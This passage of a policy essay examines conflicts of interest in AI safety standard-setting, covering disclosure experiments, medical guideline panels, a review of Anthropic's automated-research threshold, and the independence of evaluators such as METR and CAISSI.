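Hogarth kept his job at Plural, the venture capital fund he had founded. He agreed to stay out of Plural's decisions about companies directly within the institute's scope, and out of government purchases from companies in which he had an interest. He also agreed not to share what he learned in office with his outside businesses.

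Outsiders still have to trust the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on several points. The register gives no amounts, buyers or sale dates, and it mentions other investments that officials thought irrelevant without naming them. The department first published it on 18 October 2024, sixteen months after he started. By then Britain had held its AI safety summit and the companies had signed the Seoul commitments. The recusals may have worked in the meantime, but nobody outside government could have known whether they did.

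### Ten thousand copied bills

Hogarth's register covers a person's interests, so it would not show that a company had written a paragraph of policy. American state legislatures have long used text written by others. In 2019 USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, published a two-year investigation of model bills, which companies, industry groups and think tanks write for legislators to copy.

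The two newspapers used an algorithm to compare known model bills with nearly a million bills from all 50 states and Congress. They found at least 10,000 bills from the previous eight years that were almost entirely copied from model bills. More than 2,100 of these had become law, and more than 4,000 benefited industry.

About a fifth of the copied bills passed, but we can't tell whether copying helped them without knowing how often ordinary bills pass. A copied bill isn't necessarily bad. Some of the model bills required sex offenders to register or made it easier for soldiers to vote. The Uniform Commercial Code spread from state to state in much the same way, but everyone knew who had drafted it.

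Many sponsors of the copied bills did not know where the text came from. Of more than 50 whom the reporters interviewed, half said they had knowingly sponsored model legislation, but 20 either didn't know the source or claimed to have written at least part of the text. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania legislator, was stunned to learn that he had put his name to 72 copied bills. Legislators there recruit co-sponsors with short memos that summarise a bill but leave out its wording and author. In several states, legislators heard an expert testify for a bill that made it harder to sue over asbestos, without learning that the expert belonged to the organisation behind the model bill.

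Because the algorithm looked for matching wording, it missed bills that took an idea and rephrased it. For example, OpenAI's biology threshold refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" for novices. A bill covering models that "give people with basic training substantially more help than any tool of 2021 did" would adopt the same threshold, including its baseline year, but a search for copied text would probably miss it. The search also needs a source to compare against, and a private draft that a lobbyist emailed to an aide isn't in any database. In such cases, only the people who supplied or received the text can tell the public where it came from.

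### Advisers who admit a conflict

Disclosure could make things worse, according to *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), which tested the natural expectation that it makes readers more sceptical and writers more careful. Cain gives the details in his doctoral thesis of the same title.

The experimenters recruited 147 students and had some of them guess the value of coins in six jars. The guessers saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more for more accurate guesses. Before guessing, each received a written suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar up close and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, while others had a conflict of interest because they earned more if the guess was too high. Half of these conflicted advisers worked under a disclosure rule, so the guesser also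 saw a note in large bold type under the suggestion with details of how the adviser was paid.

The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average | No conflict | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
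| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest inflated their suggestions, and they added a further $4 when they knew the guesser would see a note disclosing the conflict. Guessers who saw the note discounted the advice more, but by less than $2.50, so they made larger errors. Cain suggests that advisers may exaggerate to compensate for the discounting they expect, and may also feel less guilty about misleading someone whom the note has warned.

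The average guess after disclosure was almost exactly right, but only because the students tended to underestimate the jars and the inflated advice happened to offset this. Individual guesses were more scattered. The fall in the guessers' earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Cain's second experiment avoided the problem by using four real houses near the university in Pittsburgh, whose prices averaged about $190,000. The 261 participants had better information and kept the same partner for all four houses, and advisers disclosed by hand. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,500 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,137 when they hid the conflict and $255,394 when they disclosed it. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports the team's follow-up work.

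The behavioural scientist Sunita Sah repeated the house-price study directly in 2019. Advisers again gave more biased advice when they disclosed, but she found little or no evidence that the people they advised guessed any worse. Recipients came out financially worse off only when she combined the two studies, so the effect on advisers is better established than the harm to recipients. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, repeated the coin-jar experiment with advisers who had a reputation to protect, and also concluded that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse.

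Other experiments had the opposite result. Disclosure reduced bias when recipients got feedback about past advice, when they could punish bad advisers, or when the advisers belonged to a profession that expects them to put clients first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot. Advisers often gave figures that everyone, including themselves, could see were impossible, whereas real experts usually work within a range of defensible answers and may believe their own advice. Cain is defending his own result, but the reply fits safety thresholds rather well, because nobody can prove that a drafter who proposed 60% instead of 50% was lying.

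A legislature is better placed than a student looking at a jar, because it can ask for a second opinion and has months to decide. But a company that wants a threshold of 50%, and knows that everyone will see its name on the proposal, could still exaggerate by asking for 70% and letting the committee bargain it down.

Expert readers don't necessarily use a disclosure either. Lab Manager's *Conflict of Interest Disclosures Don't Alter the Recommendations of Peer Reviewers* describes an experiment in which most journal peer reviewers did not change their assessment of a paper when they learned of its authors' conflicts of interest. They may have judged the papers on their merits, or they may not have known how much to discount them. *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* reports that Jerome Kassirer, a former editor of the New England Journal of Medicine,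 doubts that anyone but a highly specialised expert can spot a biased opinion.

### What disclosure is good for

Advisers in Cain's experiments could not refuse the conflict, but many do when given a choice. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, first reproduced Cain's result with a different task, in which advisers helped others estimate the number of filled dots in a grid. Then they let a new group of advisers choose between a payment that created a conflict and one that didn't. When the recipient would not find out, 63% chose the conflict. When they had to disclose it, 33% did, and their advice was on average much closer to the truth. Recipients were right 35% of the time, compared with 14% without disclosure.

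This is the strongest experimental argument for disclosing authorship of public standards, but it applies only if people know about the rule before they acquire the interest. A consultant who will have to publish a list of clients may turn down a client. An employee whose share options vested years ago can no longer decline them, though Hogarth's case shows that an official can still sell their holdings.

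It also matters who does the disclosing. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023), a review of Sah's own research, describes a game in which advisers earned a reward if another player chose the clearly worse of two lotteries. When the advisers disclosed this themselves, 84% of players followed the bad advice, partly because they felt awkward about depriving the adviser of the reward. When a third party disclosed it, 52% did. In an earlier version of the game, 52% also followed the bad advice when nobody disclosed anything. Third-party disclosure seems to have removed the social pressure without making people much more sceptical.

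In an experiment with about 1,900 patients, the Cleveland Clinic wrote to some of them before an appointment to say that their doctor had received $20,000 or more from industry. Afterwards, 57% of those patients were aware of the payments, but they trusted their doctor as much as other patients did and kept their appointments just as often. Changing doctors is a lot of trouble, and changing the safety rules one lives under is harder still, so a disclosure about a public standard is most useful to someone who can reject the text or exclude its author from the deliberations.

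Recusal depends on disclosure. Under the American statute, an official can't get a waiver without first disclosing the interest, and a colleague can't object to a conflict that nobody has mentioned. Outsiders may also judge a conflict differently from the department that approved it. In 2026, Matt Clifford, who chaired the British research agency ARIA, took a senior job at Anthropic, which sold its services to the agency. The department had approved the arrangement and designed safeguards. Members of a House of Commons committee asked what assessment the department had made and whether it would publish it. Clifford gave up the chair within five days of the arrangement first coming before Parliament, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. His departure shows that publicity can end an arrangement that an internal review approved, though it doesn't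 prove that the safeguards were inadequate.

### Medicine limits the conflicted

Doctors face a similar problem with clinical guidelines. Panels of experts write them, other doctors largely follow them, and drug companies pay many of the experts. In 2011 the US Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, published *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust*. The report recommended that candidates declare their interests in writing before a panel's members are chosen. It also went beyond disclosure, recommending that members sell investments the guideline could affect. Panels, it said, should have no members with conflicts of interest if possible, and never more than a minority. It also said that nobody with a conflict should chair a panel, and that the organisations paying for a guideline should have no role in writing it.

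Disclosure alone had done little to keep people with conflicts of interest off panels. *Does Conflict of Interest Disclosure Worsen Bias?* (2012), by the editors of PLoS Medicine, describes the task force revising the main American manual of mental disorders. Although the psychiatrists' association had adopted a new policy on conflicts, nearly 70% of the task force had financial ties to drug companies, up from 57% for the previous edition. Everyone responsible for the section on sleep disorders had such ties. Under the Institute's rule, that task force could not have gone ahead.

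It is uncertain whether panels with conflicts of interest recommend different things from panels without them. Camilla Nejstgaard and co-authors reviewed the evidence in 2020 for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research. Across four studies covering 86 guidelines, those with financial conflicts were 1.26 times as likely to favour the drug or device in question. If 50% of unconflicted guidelines recommended a drug, 63% of conflicted ones would. But the plausible range ran from 0.93 to 1.69, or about 47% to 85% in the same example, so there may be no difference.

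For advisory committees, the ratio was 1.20, and the range also just included no difference. When the reviewers combined guidelines and committee reports with opinion pieces and review articles, the ratio was again 1.26, and the range narrowed to between 1.09 and 1.44. So there is probably a moderate association. Money may not explain all of it, because a company is likely to hire doctors who already think well of its drug and would have recommended it anyway.

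The Institute's rule doesn't depend on settling this, because a panel can find an unconflicted chair fairly easily and a bad guideline can harm many patients. The same reasoning applies to AI standards, where there is less evidence of bias but mistakes are also less likely to be noticed afterwards. Limiting conflicted members to a minority also addresses the European Commission's objection that a ban on conflicts would drive out expertise, since some company engineers could still take part. JTC 21, where companies and consultancies had only a slim majority in the Observatory's count, might need only modest changes to comply, though it would first have to find out who the consultants' clients are.

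### A disclosure record for one clause

A register of interests is organised by person, but someone reading a standard wants to know who wrote a particular sentence. A record attached to each important clause would link the text to the people who wrote it. In the invented example below, a ministry has adopted a biology threshold originally written by Norvane, an AI developer.

| Entry | What the ministry publishes |
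|---|---|
| Clause | Developers must add strong safeguards before releasing a model that helps people with no laboratory training complete more than 50% of the steps in a reference protocol |
| Source text | Norvane's safety framework, version 4, section 2, dated 9 February, with a copy on file. Norvane's threshold was 60%, for people with basic training |
| Drafter | E. Lind, on loan to the ministry since March, who also helped write the source text |
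| Employer | Norvane, which pays her salary and is keeping her job open |
| Equity | Norvane share options, worth about $400,000 at the last valuation |
| Funding | The ministry paid for the drafting. A foundation whose largest donor has invested in Norvane paid for the reference protocol |
| Changes | 12 May: 60% became 50%, which is stricter, at the request of the public health agency. 3 June: "basic training" became "no laboratory training", which is looser, at Lind's request |
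| Approval | 20 June: three examiners with no stake in any developer, by two votes to one, with the dissent attached |

The changes matter more than the money. Suppose that with a certain model's help, people with basic training complete 58% of the steps and people with no training complete 44%. Norvane's original text would not have covered the model, because its threshold was 60%. After 12 May the threshold was 50%, so the clause covered the model. After 3 June the clause measured untrained people instead, and their 44% was below the threshold. A ministry could truthfully announce, "we lowered the company's threshold from 60% to 50%", even though the safeguards would not apply to this model.

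Lind may have had a good reason for her change. Perhaps the agency worried about lone attackers with no training, or "basic training" was too vague to test. The record lets a rival, a journalist or the dissenting examiner ask her about the exact date and wording. Without it, they would have only the final text and perhaps a rumour that somebody from Norvane was involved.

Her stock options are a simpler matter. An American official who held them would have needed a written waiver before working on the clause, and the record could include that waiver. Under the Institute of Medicine's rules, she could have sat on the panel if members with conflicts of interest were a minority, but she could not have chaired it. The ministry could also have let her explain Norvane's text to the drafters and had someone else write the clause.

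The drafter's entry has to cover more than money, because Lind would be attached to a threshold she helped invent even if she sold all her options. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025), a study of how conflicts affect the credibility of economics research, counts professional and ideological stakes as well as financial ones. Listing what the drafter has already written on the same question is easy to check and not intrusive, unlike declaring an ideology.

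Keeping such a record for every sentence of a long standard would make the useful entries hard to find, so a ministry might limit it to thresholds, definitions and exemptions. Given Sah's results on disclosure by third parties, an official other than the drafter should fill it in. The record could give share values in broad bands to protect privacy. The ministry would have to publish it with the draft and update it after each change, because the people best placed to question the edit of 3 June need to see the record before the examiners vote on 20 June.

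## What would an independent review check, and who is independent enough to do it?

The three examiners can see from Norvane's disclosure record who changed the biology clause and when, but they still have to decide whether the clause is good. A thorough examiner would do about seven things: trace the clause to its source, look for evidence that didn't come from the author, compare alternatives (including stricter ones), work out who gains from the wording, invite and answer objections, change or reject the text, and set a date for another review.

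Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a good test case because outsiders have already examined parts of it. A company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, with automation as a plausible cause. Suppose a government wants to require every developer to add safeguards at that point, and asks a panel to review the wording before adopting it.

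### Anthropic's research threshold in front of a panel

The panel would start by tracing where the doubling came from. METR and Anthropic published the general scheme in 2023, including the pause. A later version of Anthropic's policy compared progress with the average pace between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated that pace at roughly a 35-fold scale-up a year, so two years of progress in one meant a scale-up of a little over 1,000-fold. Google DeepMind's framework also used a doubling for a while, with different baseline years.

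When two frameworks both use a doubling, one company may have followed the other instead of reaching the same answer independently. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, so a government that copied the number today would get a trigger without the consequence the company originally attached to it.

A reviewer would next look for evidence from someone other than Anthropic. There is an argument that doubling the speed of research is dangerous, but hardly any data. Safeguards take time to build, so if research goes twice as fast, a safety team has half as long to prepare for the same advance. That's true, but the argument applies about as well to 1.8 or 2.2, so it doesn't explain why the threshold should be 2.

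The panel could use METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to judge whether anyone can measure the pace. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal estimates and interviews with researchers. METR found that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times. The best outside measurement so far therefore can't show whether the company is above or below a threshold of 2.

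The panel would also need to see the evidence METR saw. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so a panel working from the public version would have to take METR's word for much of it. Mowshowitz also reports that adding the newest internal models raised one estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A panel that could study only released models might therefore underestimate the speed-up.

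Then the alternatives. Suppose the pace of research rises smoothly from the normal rate to double the normal rate over twelve months, and carries on rising in the same proportion. The panel could compare three possible triggers:

| Trigger | Months until a developer reaches it | Progress by then, in months at the normal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times normal | 7 | 9 |
| 2 times normal | 12 | 17 |
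| 3 times normal | 19 | 35 |

Moving the trigger from 1.5 to 2 delays the safeguards by five calendar months, during which the developer makes more than eight months of normal progress. Moving it from 2 to 3 delays them by another seven calendar months, during which the developer makes about seventeen months of normal progress. The figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever progress is speeding up, which is a reason to prefer an early trigger if safeguards are slow to build. However, measurements this imprecise will sometimes set off an early trigger by mistake.

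The panel should consider a threshold based on what a model can do, too. Anthropic's earlier policy also included one for whether a model could fully automate the work of a junior researcher. Outsiders could test a released model for that without company data, whereas only the company can supply the figures needed to measure the pace of its research. But a test of one job may miss a company whose research speeds up because thousands of AI agents each do a small part of many jobs.

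Who gains from the wording depends partly on the baseline. Suppose the public rule requires more safeguards when a developer speeds up enough relative to its own past. Developer A used to improve by 20 points a year on some index and Developer B by 10, and now both improve by 25. B must add safeguards because its pace is 2.5 times its baseline, while A can carry on because its pace is only 1.25 times its baseline, even though both are moving at the same speed and A is probably ahead. A leading company could propose this rule without intending to favor itself, because it knows its own record best. Measuring everyone against one fixed industry pace would remove the advantage.

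The words "observes or expects" also matter. In November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it told investors in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it wrote in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

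If the rule didn't include the word "expects", a developer in Anthropic's position could have said truthfully that its current models hadn't triggered anything. The word makes the rule apply earlier, but it also makes the rule depend on the company's own forecast, which an enforcement lawyer would find hard to contradict. It isn't clear which way the company would want to shade that forecast, because faster research may please investors but also brings obligations.

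The panel would get some good objections when it asked for them. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days before Anthropic's announcement to investors, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra went further and said that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" looked already crossed. Small developers would presumably object for a different reason, since a start-up with one model and no research history has no pace of research to report.

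A panel should ask for the kind of answer Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave about the redactions. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they make it "harder for others to check METR's work", but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give rivals a roadmap. That is a decent reason to withhold the evidence from the public, but not from examiners who have promised to keep it confidential.

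So far nobody outside Anthropic has been able to make it change a threshold, although criticism has had some effect. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February 2026 report didn't adequately support its conclusion that models up to Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk through automated research. This is different from finding that the risk was high. METR then issued an updated review that anticipated changes to the public report, and it expected Anthropic to make them.

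Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not requested a review of the August report, though METR reviewed parts of it. Neither the Trust's powers nor METR's reviews would let an outsider reject the threshold.

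A government panel would have that power, and it would probably send this clause back. A threshold based on pace seems worth keeping, but the text would need fixed baseline years, one industry-wide pace, and a lower trigger, perhaps 1.5, at which a developer must notify the regulator and open its data. The panel would also need to hold its next review soon, because if research is going at twice the normal rate, an annual review lets two years of ordinary progress go by. Since Anthropic says it has met the threshold, the rule would apply to at least one developer from its first day, and the panel would soon have to decide what comes after it.

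### What outsiders find when they mark the frameworks

Checking one threshold took seven steps, and a framework contains dozens of commitments. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, attempted a broader check when it scored twelve developers for *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Its researchers wrote 65 weighted criteria. For each company and criterion, 780 pairs in all, they recorded a score, supporting quotations, their reasons and a suggested improvement. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest, at 8%.

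The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the best score any company got on each criterion. If one company scored 75% for its risk officer and 0% for internal audit, and another scored 0% and 50%, their averages would be 37.5% and 25%, but a company that matched the higher score on each criterion would average 62.5%. Across all 65 criteria, the ceiling was 54%, three times the median.

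| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Companies could score highest on governance, probably because they can copy banks in having a risk officer or an audit committee, while nobody has a mature method for analysing the risks of frontier AI. Even so, the typical company had no senior executive dedicated to risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

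Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it will accept. This was the weakest part, and it matters most to a government thinking of borrowing thresholds. The companies mostly use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a number or a condition that anyone could check. If Anthropic had written that it would accept, for example, a one in 10,000 chance of a given catastrophe each year, a panel could ask whether a trigger at double the normal pace keeps the risk below that. Without such a figure, the panel has to supply its own. Several companies also measure risk partly against what competitors are doing, and SaferAI's researchers warn that this could let all of them loosen their standards together.

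The exact percentages warrant caution. The criteria come from practices that nuclear power, aviation and finance took decades to develop. They follow a 2025 paper whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the scoring, so SaferAI both set the criteria and applied them. Another group could weight the criteria differently and change the ranking. The scores also give credit for a commitment regardless of its quality, so a company could get credit for a precise threshold that was far too high. They cover what companies write rather than what they do. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge these judgement calls, and they published their reasons for each score so that a company can dispute it.

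None of this affects the main finding much. A government that adopted the best existing framework whole would leave two-thirds of SaferAI's standard unmet, and one that combined the best clauses from all twelve frameworks would still leave nearly half unmet.

### When an authority copies the applicant

When manufacturers applied to renew the EU's approval of glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup, they submitted studies along with their own evaluation of the published research, and it is unclear how thoroughly officials checked what they wrote. Germany prepared the first assessment for the other EU countries, and its Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) wrote the part on health. The BfR concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer, whereas in 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed it as probably carcinogenic. The EU renewed the approval for five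 years in late 2017.

Members of the European Parliament from three political groups then commissioned a comparison of the BfR's text with the application. Stefan Weber, an Austrian plagiarism researcher, and Helmut Burtscher, a biochemist at the environmental group Global 2000, published it in January 2019. In the chapters that assessed published studies on health risks, they classed 50.1% of the text as plagiarism, meaning that the BfR had presented the applicants' words as its own, and a further 22.7% as other copying. The passage explaining how the BfR had evaluated the literature also came from the applicants.

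The BfR rejected the charge. It said that authorities in Europe and elsewhere routinely copy passages from an application into their reports when they have checked them critically and agree with them. For much of the text this is a fair defence. If an applicant writes that a study used 50 rats in each group, nobody benefits when an official rewords it. Burtscher's employer also campaigned against glyphosate, but anyone can repeat the comparison of the two texts.

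The defence is much weaker for judgements. An applicant gains if a study that found tumours is judged unreliable, and in those chapters the authority adopted the applicants' view on which studies to trust. The BfR may have checked every such judgement and agreed with it, but the text would be the same if it had copied the judgements without checking them.

The EU's food-safety and chemicals agencies also decided that the evidence didn't justify treating glyphosate as a carcinogen, and the EU renewed it again in 2023 for ten years, so it would be wrong to conclude that the earlier approval was a mistake. The problem was that Europeans thought they had two assessments when, for long passages, they had one. For the 2023 renewal, four countries shared the initial assessment, and a 2019 law made the applicants' studies public.

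An AI regulator could easily repeat the error. A developer might submit its threshold with a few paragraphs arguing that a stricter test, which its model fails, is uninformative. A busy official might agree and copy those paragraphs into the regulator's own text. A panel could guard against this by writing its own view of any disputed test before reading the developer's, and by marking in the published text whatever it took from the application.

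### Is METR independent of Anthropic?

METR would bring more knowledge of Anthropic's systems to the panel's work than almost anyone else. Amodei proposed in September 2026 that developers give embedded evaluators such as METR access much like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sacks replied the next day in a post that Townhall reproduced, telling Amodei and Altman to stop pretending that METR was independent "when it is intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

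In a report quoted by Gyges (2026) in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, METR said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have a conflict of interest. METR also grew out of the research centre of Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee.

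The claims about investors mix fact and inference. The most widely read version, a post by the writer Kevin Bass, drew nearly five million views. He argued that Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder, uses his stake in Anthropic to support charitable organisations that fund METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* relays the argument and notes that the outlet had not checked it. Forbes has estimated that the stake Moskovitz and his wife moved into a nonprofit was at most 0.8% of the company, a share worth more than $7 billion at its May valuation. Moskovitz says that his Anthropic shares all belong to the foundation and that he gets no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, one of the grant-makers in Bass's account, says the shares did not go to his organisation.

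METR's own list of donors is better evidence than Bass's diagram. The list doesn't include Moskovitz's organisations, though it is incomplete and includes funds that pool many people's money. It does include Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt founded with his wife, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021, and Schmidt took part. If they still hold shares, some of METR's money comes from people who would gain if Anthropic did well. This supports Sacks's word "intertwined" more directly than the chain through Moskovitz.

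METR's policies answer part of the charge. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. But AI companies do give it large amounts of free tokens, the units in which they sell the use of their models. METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its assessments. Its income is also fairly diverse, with supporters ranging from the Pew Charitable Trusts to Britain's AI Security Institute. METR's *Updates* records commitments of about $71 million over six months. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

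METR's findings give little sign of favouritism. METR publicly rejected the reasoning in Anthropic's February report and suggested that the company had missed its own warning sign in July. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. A critic could say that alarming findings suit Anthropic, because they make its models sound powerful and support Amodei's case for legislation. But that argument isn't much use if it treats both mild and harsh reviews as proof of bias. The test of METR's independence would be a review that hurt Anthropic's commercial or political interests in a way the company hadn't already chosen to discuss.

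Authorship raises a different concern that has received less attention. METR says it prototyped the approach on which many developers have built their policies. It could therefore be quite good at judging whether Anthropic kept to its threshold, but less well placed to judge whether such thresholds are a sensible basis for law. Changing how METR is paid wouldn't remove this limitation. To judge the basis for law, a government would want someone with no attachment to the idea.

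Gyges's other point, about authority, seems a better guide to METR's independence than its connections are. Anthropic decides what METR can see, held the right to redact non-public information from METR's reports, and can end the arrangement. METR kept the right to say whether redactions affected its findings, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Those are good terms for an invited reviewer, but unlike a bank examiner, METR needs permission from the company it reviews to come back.

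The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, say the inquiry concerns the potential dangers of AI and began earlier in the year, before Sacks's post. Two weeks after the confirmation, the agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, privacy and safeguards, and planned to subpoena third parties, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Neither account links the inquiry to METR's funding, so the inquiry doesn't support the charge that METR is compromised.

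### A reviewer that answers to the White House

A government laboratory doesn't need donors or a company's goodwill to exist. But the American one, CAISSI, has not had much independence in 2026. In November the Associated Press, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, reported that officials had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics told the AP that CAISSI might now alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money.

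CAISSI could use more money. It gets $10 million a year, which is about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives and a seventh of what METR's donors committed in six months.

By then the centre had already stopped publishing its assessments of models. In June, White House officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop while they put the president's cybersecurity order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They also told it to take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Musk's AI company. It went on testing models internally. OpenAI had talked to officials about preserving the centre's power, and later asked for more funding for it, which suggests that companies don't always want weak reviewers. A company may well prefer a familiar civilian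 laboratory to an unfamiliar intelligence agency.

Security may explain some of the silence. If a test shows that a model can break into a hospital's network, a detailed public report would help attackers. But security doesn't explain why the centre should stop publishing altogether, or why its staff should report to the president's office outside the normal chain of command.

The president's control over CAISSI would make its reviews less credible even if nobody altered a sentence of them. The White House removed Burns, reportedly over his connection with Anthropic. If CAISSI then reviewed the research threshold and found Anthropic's wording too loose, the company could call the verdict political, and outsiders couldn't rule that out. If CAISSI approved the wording of a company on good terms with the president, that company's rivals would say the same. Either verdict would be more believable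 if the centre published all its reviews on a fixed schedule, because the White House couldn't then choose which ones the public saw. Congress could require this even though the Supreme Court has left the president in control of nearly every agency.

### Rules for the reviewers

Every reviewer depends on somebody for money or access, so the useful question is which kinds of dependence the rules can limit. METR has chosen to be funded by donors rather than fees. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), written when Apollo was also a nonprofit, argues that evaluators should be fairly paid for their work, as in established industries. Fees give an evaluator a steadier income, but also a reason not to upset the customers who pay them.

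*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for independent review. Outside experts with deep access to confidential information would check whether developers' safety claims are true. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor. People moving between auditors and developers, in either direction, would face a waiting period. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

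Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has inspected American accounting firms since the scandals of the early 2000s. This body could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Under the White House Accord, by contrast, each company picks its own external auditor and no public body checks the choice.

Two of the paper's other proposals would have helped with the research threshold. Under the first, auditors could set their own measures and criteria instead of only confirming the company's, so they could have tried a different baseline. Under the second, boards, executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report, while the public would see a summary or redacted version. McCandlish's worry about handing rivals a roadmap doesn't apply to a regulator who reads the report confidentially.

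The paper's authors would gain from more auditing. Several work for METR, Apollo Research or SaferAI, which might do the audits or set the standards for them, and others work for a testing company and an insurance business. The authors disclosed their affiliations, and being listed does not mean an author endorses every claim. The list also includes Anderljung, who helped write the EU's Code, and Ball, who joined OpenAI six months later, which is another sign of how small the field is. However, their proposals mostly restrict people like themselves, and a waiting period in both directions would limit evaluators' access to some of their best-paid career options.

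Auditing also has technical limits. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Until they are, even an auditor with no ties to the developer will rely partly on what the developer chooses to reveal.

Checking whether a company keeps its promises is a narrower job than deciding whether those promises should bind everyone. The Commission and the AI Board had the wider job when they assessed the EU's Code, and they did it in three weeks with the deadline imminent. A panel for the research threshold could include reviewers with different weaknesses: METR for its knowledge of Anthropic's data, CAISSI or the British institute for testing, and academics who had no part in designing such thresholds to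 question the whole approach. Each could publish its own opinion on the same unredacted file. If the White House silenced CAISSI or Anthropic fell out with METR, readers would notice that an opinion was missing.
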